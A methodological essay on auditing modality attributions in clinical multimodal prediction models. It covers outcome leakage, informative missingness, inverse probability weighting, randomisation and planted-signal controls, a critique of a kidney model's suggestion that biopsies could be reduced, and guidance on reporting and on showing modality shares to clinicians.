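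The clearest signs of leakage are a large share for the notes, a very high AUROC, and high attributions for words about death or end-of-life care. But the shares can look balanced if several modalities leak. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a mortality model that learns from the time at which staff switch off the ventilator. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its intensive-care model had received each patient's total length of stay, listed next to age and sex. An analyst who saw only a moderate share for "background data" would have had no reason to suspect the leak.

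Diagnosis codes often leak the outcome because hospitals finalise them after discharge. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used these codes alone to predict death in hospital across 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and the codes that most raised the predicted risk included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The paper also reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC, of which 92 predicted an event during the same admission. Of those 92, 37 used the admission's own diagnosis codes, although the database's documentation warns against it.

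Removing a leaking modality and removing a useful one both cause a large loss in performance, so this test doesn't expose leakage. The follow-up is to set the time of prediction, drop everything recorded later, retrain the model and recompute the profile. Ramadan and colleagues advise filtering by the time the record system stored an entry, because other timestamps can be earlier than when staff could have seen it. A flag marking a diagnosis as present on admission doesn't help, since coders add the flag afterwards.

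If the AUROC and the notes' share both fall after filtering, the later notes supplied part of the performance. The fall doesn't show whether those notes stated the outcome or just contained newer measurements, but neither would be available when the model is used. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports results for the first 48 hours alongside those for the full stay, and marks the full-stay results as inflated.

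A discharge summary is a legitimate input if the prediction is made after the summary becomes available. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) sets the prediction time at discharge or when the summary becomes available, whichever is later, and predicts death within the next 90 days.

Notes filtered by time can still contain clues to the outcome. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, predicted which of 1,956 spine surgery patients would go home the next day. They filtered the notes by timestamp, but SHAP still gave some of the highest attributions to "discharge", "dc" and words about timing, because surgeons had already written down their discharge plans. Masking such words in the training notes and retraining produced a model with better-calibrated probabilities,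 but it found fewer of the patients who went home, and its AUROC did not consistently improve.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that masking has limits. A model can infer a masked "tomorrow" from the words "likely home" before it. Some of the masked words may also reflect sound clinical planning, which a model could properly use if the plan existed at prediction time.

Their filter may itself have leaked the outcome. For patients who went home the day after surgery, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they removed notes from the day before discharge onwards, which could leave several days of notes for a long stay. They describe the inputs elsewhere as notes from the day of surgery only, so it is unclear whether the inputs included later notes. A cut-off should be the same for every patient and should never depend on when the outcome occurred.

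### A test whose ordering signals risk

Doctors order some tests because they are worried about a patient, so the presence or absence of a value predicts the outcome. This is called informative missingness. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes* points out that a sepsis model will learn to associate an order for a lactate test with sepsis, and will get worse if the hospital starts ordering the test more often.

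In the profile, a test order receives attribution if the baseline is the model's code for a missing test, but not if the baseline is a normal result. The order also receives no attribution if the study includes only patients who had the test and the baseline marks the test as done, although the model may still use the order in practice.

To separate the order from the result, the researcher can keep the marker for having had the test and scramble the results among the patients who had it. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have a lactate test:

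| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, high lactate | 40 | 35 |
| Tested, normal lactate | 20 | 105 |
| Not tested | 40 | 760 |

A model gives a score of 2 for a high result, 1 for a normal result and 0 for no test. Its AUROC is 0.74. Shuffling the results among the tested patients lowers the AUROC to 0.72 on average, while coding everyone as untested lowers it to 0.50. Nearly all of the model's ability to rank patients therefore comes from the doctors' decision to order the test.

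That may be acceptable, because the decision to test reflects real information about the patient. But a model that mostly repeats the doctors' concern is of limited use to them, and it would lose that information at a hospital that tests everyone.

### How missing data distort a modality's value

Missing data also affects estimates of how useful a modality is. Researchers often compare models only on patients who have every modality, as Hooman and colleagues did with their three-input model. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison can mislead a hospital deciding whether to collect a modality from every patient.

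One of their simulated examples can be worked by hand. Half of 1,000 patients have a finding on the ECG, half have a finding on the chest X-ray, and the two are independent. A patient has the disease only if both findings are present. Doctors order the X-ray for 80% of patients with the ECG finding and 20% of the others, so 400 patients with the finding and 100 without it have complete data. These are the AUROCs:

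| | Patients with both tests | All patients |
|---|---|---|
| ECG alone | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| X-ray alone | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain from adding the X-ray | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The two tests are equally informative, but the complete cases make the X-ray look far better and double its apparent gain. Most patients with complete data have the ECG finding, so the ECG can do little to tell them apart. (The paper's printed formula gives the reverse ordering rates, but its results match these.)

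The correction is inverse probability weighting. Each complete case gets the weight

weight = 1 / (probability of having complete data, given what is known about the patient)

Patients with the ECG finding get a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and the others get 1 / 0.2 = 5. The 400 patients with the finding then count as 500, and the 100 without it also count as 500, as in the full population. In real data, a separate model has to estimate these probabilities. Choi and colleagues apply the weights both when training the models and when measuring their performance. In their simulations, weighting both steps gave results closest to those of models trained and tested on everyone.

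They applied this to detecting structural heart disease in 98,397 adults with an ECG and a heart ultrasound, of whom only 12,587 had a chest X-ray. Besides measuring performance, they estimated how much of the information about the disease was only in the X-ray, only in the ECG, in both, or available only by combining the two. The X-ray's unique information was about 5% of the total without weighting and 1.8% with it.

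This fall is largely due to an increase in the total. The X-ray's unique information rounds to 0.01 in both analyses, while the information it shares with the ECG rises from 0.10 to 0.48. The performance figures are more direct evidence that the X-ray contributed very little. After weighting, the AUROC was 0.82 for the ECG alone and 0.83 with the X-ray added.

The method assumes that recorded information fully explains who gets the test. If doctors order X-rays because a patient looks unwell and nobody records that impression, the correction isn't guaranteed to work, and analysts can't detect the problem from the data. The method also assumes that every kind of patient has some chance of having complete data. Where that chance is small, a few patients get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable.

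The ICYM2I weights can also correct an average of IG attributions across patients, though they leave each patient's attributions unchanged. If the X-ray's share of attribution averages 60% for patients with the ECG finding and 20% for the others, the average over complete cases is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. The weighted average is 40%, which estimates what the average would be if every patient had an X-ray.

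### Planting a known signal

A positive control tests whether the analysis can detect a signal known to be there. The researcher could add a small square to the X-rays of 90% of the patients who died and 10% of the survivors, then retrain the model. Before looking at any attributions, the researcher needs to check that the model learned the signal by adding the square to unmarked X-rays and recording how far the output moves, much as Adebayo and colleagues did. If it did, the X-ray's share of the attribution should be higher than in models trained on the original images with the same seeds.

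The result of the comparison depends on which patients it includes. Suppose the original model is F = n + x and the retrained one is F = 0.3n + 0.3x + 1.4s, where s is the square and the baseline has none of the three. For a patient with all three, the X-ray's share rises from 50% to 1.7 / 2.0 = 85%. For a patient without the square it stays at 50%, so an average over all patients would understate the increase. Adebayo and colleagues likewise advise testing inputs that contain the suspected signal, and explaining the output that the signal is supposed to raise.

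The same test should be run on the other modalities, for example by planting a neutral word in the notes. If the share rises for a planted square but not for a planted word with a similar effect, the profile is biased towards the image. A further version adds the square at random, so that it doesn't help predict the outcome. A higher share would then be a false alarm.

Passing the test shows that the analysis can detect a signal of that kind and strength in that modality. It doesn't show that the original model is free of shortcuts, or that the analysis would detect a weaker or more diffuse shortcut, such as a blurred background. If the test fails even though the model's output responds to the square, the baseline or the method of summing attributions is probably at fault. If the output doesn't respond, the model never learned the signal, and the test needs a stronger one.

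### Randomising the weights or the labels

A negative control removes what the model learned to test whether the attribution profile changes. The quickest way is to replace the trained weights with random ones and run IG again. Suppose a linear model has 90 inputs from the notes and 10 laboratory values, all one unit from their baselines. With random weights of similar size, the notes get about 90% of the absolute attribution because they have more inputs. If the notes also get about 90% with the trained weights, that share may reflect the number of inputs rather than anything the model learned.

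A trained model can produce the same average for good reasons, so a match isn't proof. Comparing the shares patient by patient, over several sets of random weights, is a stronger test.

Some image methods fail this control. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which attribution maps stayed nearly identical after the weights were randomised, perhaps because the maps mostly traced edges in the image. Chapagai and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps passed. When they randomised the last layer, the new maps' correlation with the originals was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. Yet the original maps could not reliably separate correct findings from false ones. Passing shows that the attributions depend on the trained weights, but the model may still have learned something medically unsound.

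The slower version shuffles the outcomes among the training patients and retrains the model. The new model has no real relationship to learn, so its AUROC on new patients should be close to 0.5. Its shares show what a profile looks like when no modality is informative. If the original model's profile looks the same as the profiles from several shuffles and seeds, it is weak evidence that the leading modality carries information about the outcome.

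If a model's attribution profile differs from the one obtained with shuffled outcomes, it depends on a real link between the inputs and the outcomes in the data, but that link can be a shortcut or a leak. For example, a model that relies on the word "expired" in discharge summaries could pass all of these controls. The notes' share of the attribution would change with random weights and with shuffled outcomes, and the analysis could still detect a planted square. Checking when each note entered the record would expose the leak.

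## Reporting the result and judging what it supports

An importance profile can pass every check described so far and still not support the conclusion drawn from it. *A multi-modal fusion model with enhanced feature representation for chronic kidney disease* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes FLEX, a model that predicts whether a patient's kidney disease will progress within three years. IG ranked biopsy images last among FLEX's four modalities, and the researchers suggested that doctors could therefore do fewer biopsies.

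### The case for fewer biopsies

Qiao and colleagues trained FLEX on 259 patients from one Chinese hospital, of whom 106 got worse. The clinical data include laboratory results, medication and past illnesses. The other modalities are proteins in the urine (proteomics), small molecules in the urine (metabolomics), and microscope images of silver-stained biopsy tissue. FLEX encodes each modality, joins the encodings and passes them to a small classifier.

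The researchers also trained versions with every combination of modalities, so the losses below are retraining losses.

| Modality | IG rank, all patients | AUROC alone | AUROC without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | 1 | 0.805 | 0.862 | 0.025 |
| Metabolomics | 2 | 0.831 | 0.853 | 0.034 |
| Proteomics | 3 | 0.795 | 0.864 | 0.023 |
| Biopsy images | 4 | 0.683 | 0.875 | 0.012 |

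The images rank last on every measure. Leaving them out lowers the AUROC only from 0.887 to 0.875, still far above the 0.727 of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, a formula that doctors already use. FLEX can also estimate a missing modality from the other three. This raised the AUROC by about 1% compared with leaving a modality out, so it would make up for most of the loss. In another 81 patients without images, the AUROC was 0.872.

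These results support a narrow conclusion: in this cohort, the silver-stained images added little to a prediction that already used the other three modalities.

### What the biopsy claim leaves out

FLEX may still have used biopsy results after the images were removed. Qiao and colleagues list the pathological diagnosis among the clinical data they collected, but the main text doesn't state whether the model received it. The main text also doesn't define "DN", one of the important clinical features, which may stand for diabetic nephropathy. A reader should check the supplement for the full list of inputs, then find out how each diagnosis was made, because doctors can also diagnose diabetic nephropathy without a biopsy. If a biopsy result was an input, a fair test would remove it along with the images and retrain the model.

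The model's results on the 81 further patients are somewhat reassuring, because it still did well even though the diagnosis was unknown for 69.1% of them. But these patients came from the same hospital, and the sample was small. If about 33 of them got worse, the same proportion as in the main group, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.96 for the AUROC.

The main group is small too. The AUROCs with and without images should be correlated, since the same difficult patients affect both. If the correlation is 0.8, the interval for the loss of 0.012 runs from about −0.02 to 0.04. Leaving out the images could therefore make no difference, or it could lower the AUROC by more than the estimated loss for any other modality. An interval this wide also leaves it unclear whether metabolomics matters more than clinical data, as the losses suggest, or less, as the IG ranks suggest.

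Changing the image encoder affected AUROC more than adding images did. With four different encoders, the full model's AUROC was 0.887, 0.876, 0.873 and 0.866, compared with 0.875 without images. Only the best encoder gave a clear gain, and two did worse than using no images. The images' low rank may therefore reflect how little an encoder can learn about kidney tissue from 259 patients, and a pathologist might see much more in the same slides.

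How much the images help also depends on which other inputs the model has. Adding them to metabolomics alone raised the AUROC by 0.002, but adding them to the clinical data alone raised it by 0.027. A hospital that doesn't run the two urine analyses would therefore lose more by leaving out the images than the headline figure suggests.

The order of the other modalities changed between patient groups. Metabolomics led among patients who got worse and proteomics among those who didn't, with clinical data second in both groups but first overall. Made-up shares show how this can happen:

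| Patients | Metabolomics | Clinical data | Proteomics | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 who got worse | 36% | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| 153 who did not | 24% | 30% | 32% | 14% |
| All 259 | 29% | 30% | 27% | 14% |

The modality that ranks first overall may not rank first in either group. Doctors also can't use the profile for a patient's own group, because nobody knows which group the patient belongs to until three years later. The images ranked last in both groups, so this problem affects claims about the other modalities more than the claim about biopsies.

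The largest gap is between predicting progression and caring for a patient. The most common diagnosis in the main group was IgA nephropathy, in which an antibody builds up in the kidney's filters. Only a biopsy can establish this diagnosis, according to *Kidney biopsy in the diagnosis of immunoglobulin A nephropathy* (Campbell, Chang and Vivarelli, 2026). Pathologists find the deposits with antibody-based staining, so FLEX's silver-stained images don't include the result of the test that defines the disease. A biopsy can also reveal a second kidney disease that needs its own treatment.

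According to *An Updated Comprehensive Review on Diseases Associated with Nephrotic Syndromes*, doctors usually don't do a biopsy when a patient has blood but no protein in the urine and normal kidney function, because the diagnosis wouldn't change the treatment. Whether a biopsy would change treatment is a different question from whether an image improves a risk score.

All 259 patients had a biopsy, and their doctors could use the result to choose a treatment. FLEX therefore learned to predict outcomes under care informed by biopsies. Without biopsies, some patients might receive different treatment and have different outcomes, so the AUROC of 0.875 might no longer apply.

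Only a study of care with fewer biopsies could settle the question, and Qiao and colleagues didn't run one. Such a study would have to weigh the harms of doing biopsies against the harms of skipping them. *Kidney Biopsy and Immuno-Rheumatological Diseases* cites a study of 5,304 biopsies in which 5.1% led to major complications, but notes that the final diagnosis differs from the doctors' first hypothesis in up to a third of cases. The hope of replacing some biopsies is reasonable. Jain and Rizk (2026), in *The expanding role of biomarkers in the management of IgA nephropathy*, describe several promising non-invasive markers, though all still need validation.

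### Five kinds of claim

The FLEX example goes from a ranking inside a model to a recommendation about patients. Sorting claims by the evidence they need makes this kind of jump easier to spot.

| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | The notes raised this patient's logit by 1.8 compared with an average patient | IG on the model that made the prediction, with a stated baseline and a small residual |
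| One trained model | This model needs the notes to rank patients well | Removal tests on that model, with more than one replacement |
| A training recipe | Models trained this way give the notes the largest share | Profiles from repeated training with new seeds and new training patients |
| The value of a data type | Notes improve the prediction of death | Retraining without the notes, with intervals, on patients like those who will use the model |
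| Patient care | Doctors can do fewer biopsies | A comparison of care with and without the change, ideally a randomised trial |

Evidence for one row doesn't automatically support the next, and it isn't always necessary to start at the top. For example, a hospital that wants to know the value of a data type can retrain the model without it instead of calculating attributions.

For FLEX, the IG ranks describe trained models, the retraining losses are evidence about the value of the images, and the suggestion about biopsies is a claim about patient care. Five-fold cross-validation produces five trained models, so the researchers could have reported a profile for each without further training. The main text gives one ranking per patient group, which doesn't show how much the ranking varied between the five models.

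Rewording a claim can move it to another row without anyone noticing. Sarpong and Commey list three statements from published applied papers that attributions alone can't support: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. A kidney researcher who inferred from FLEX that metabolism matters more than tissue damage in kidney disease would be making the third kind of claim, which is about the disease and needs a causal study.

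### What to report

The table below lists what a reader needs to judge a modality profile and compares these items with the ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026 for all additive attribution methods.

| Item | What to state | Sarpong and Commey's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Model and seeds | Type of fusion, training data, number of training runs, and which run is in use | Asks for the model and its training data, but for seeds only with sampling methods |
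| Output | Logit or probability, and the class or date | Included |
| Layer | Where IG starts, and which inputs count towards which modality | Asks how features are defined and grouped |
| Baselines | One for each modality, the model's output there, and the range of shares with other baselines | Asks for the baseline, but not for a range |
| Steps and residual | Number of steps, and the residual in output units and as a percentage | Asks for the steps and the approximation error |
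| Shares | Signed totals in output units, absolute shares, and the level at which the researcher took absolute values | Asks whether values are signed, absolute or aggregated |
| Spread | Variation between patients and between training runs | Asks for a stability score, but not for variation between training runs |
| Removal tests | What replaced each modality, the output change, the performance loss and any retraining loss | Asks for a faithfulness score, but not for removal of whole modalities |
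| Missing data | How many patients lack each modality, what the model receives instead, and whom the study excluded | Asks only how the method represents an absent feature |
| Controls | Results with randomised weights or labels and with a planted signal, and the cut-off time for the inputs | Asks for at least one randomisation test |

Sarpong and Commey also ask which axioms the method satisfies and which known failures could apply. Their checklist has no item for uncertainty from training, which they describe as an open problem. This omission is serious for modality shares because training with a new seed can change which modality has the largest share. They present the checklist as a proposal and don't claim the field has agreed on it.

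The details don't need much space. Sarpong and Commey's worked example for an image classifier covers all ten items in one paragraph, including a blurred baseline, 200 steps, and an integration error below 1% compared with a run of 2,000 steps. FLEX's main text names IG and gives the order of the modalities, but refers readers to the supplement for the method.

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for research on clinical prediction models, covers the choice of patients, the handling of missing data and the model's performance. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko and colleagues describe three guidelines for later stages. DECIDE-AI applies to the first tests with clinicians and covers ease of use, fit with the workflow and early signs of harm. SPIRIT-AI applies to the plan for a clinical trial and CONSORT-AI to its results. Bakumenko and colleagues point out that all three assume developers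 have already built suitable explanations into the system. A trial report therefore needs the attribution details in addition to what these guidelines require.

### Showing modality shares to clinicians

A clinician can use a modality share to decide which part of the record to check first. Bakumenko and colleagues support showing such explanations by citing interviews in which clinicians wanted to know which variables led to a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement. A share is also useful when the clinician has information the model doesn't. If a sensor has slipped off and most of the predicted rise in risk came through the vital signs, the clinician has good reason to doubt the prediction.

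Clinicians also seem to like attributions. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, 39 nurses and physicians saw three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care: IG attributions, changes to the patient's data that would lower the predicted risk, and a rule that was enough to produce the prediction. IG attributions increased their trust in the model and their understanding of it the most. Nearly half of the participants preferred to see several kinds together.

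But the study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. It used five artificial cases that the model rated as high risk, and an expert had confirmed that each would look high-risk to a clinician, so the participants never had to reject a false alarm. The researchers measured opinions and feature rankings, and the attributions were for single features rather than whole modalities.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or on medical concepts improved both opinions and objective measures. The reviewers consider the evidence methodologically fragile.

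Explanations can both help and mislead clinicians in the same experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. But the review lists this study among three that found problems such as over-reliance, which was more likely when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

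Attributions to individual inputs within a modality may also be unhelpful. In *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024) asked a final-year medical student to mark the relevant passages in the notes of 200 intensive-care patients, then compared these with the words that attention-based methods ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the overlap was between 0.08 and 0.17. In one case, the student marked "no melena" (no blood in the stool) and the method highlighted only "melena". A clinician who opened the notes because they had a large share of the attribution could find highlighted words that suggest the opposite of what the note means. The exact figures are uncertain because there was only one annotator, and IG might have highlighted different words.

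The evidence justifies testing modality shares with clinicians but is too limited to show that they improve care. A useful trial would randomly assign clinicians to see the prediction with or without its modality shares, include wrong predictions, and measure decisions as well as trust. Until then, a cautious display would show signed contributions from the model in use, name the comparison ("compared with an average patient in this unit"), and omit percentages when the prediction barely differs from the baseline. It would not present a large share as a reason to trust the prediction, because an input that leaks the outcome can also receive a large share.

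### A paragraph to adapt

The following paragraph reports a result for a mortality model with two modalities. The numbers are made up, and the shares come from the five training runs in the earlier worked case.

Integrated Gradients divided the change in the logit for death in hospital between the notes and the vital signs of 2,000 test patients. The change was measured from a baseline consisting of the mean embedding for the notes and the mean record for the vital signs. With 100 steps, the attributions summed to within 2% of the change for 98% of patients. In the model chosen for use, the notes had an average share of 62%, calculated from the absolute value of each modality's total. Other baselines gave 51% to 68%. Four further training runs, which differed only in the random seed and had similar AUROCs, gave 35% to 58%. Replacing the notes with their baseline lowered the chosen model's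 AUROC by 0.02, and replacing the vital signs with theirs lowered it by 0.04. Retraining without the notes lowered the mean AUROC over five runs by 0.005 (95% interval −0.010 to 0.020). All patients had both modalities, so the results may not apply to patients without notes. The notes have the larger share in the chosen model, but neither modality has the larger share consistently across training runs. The study did not test whether collecting less of either kind of data, or showing these shares to clinicians, would affect patients.
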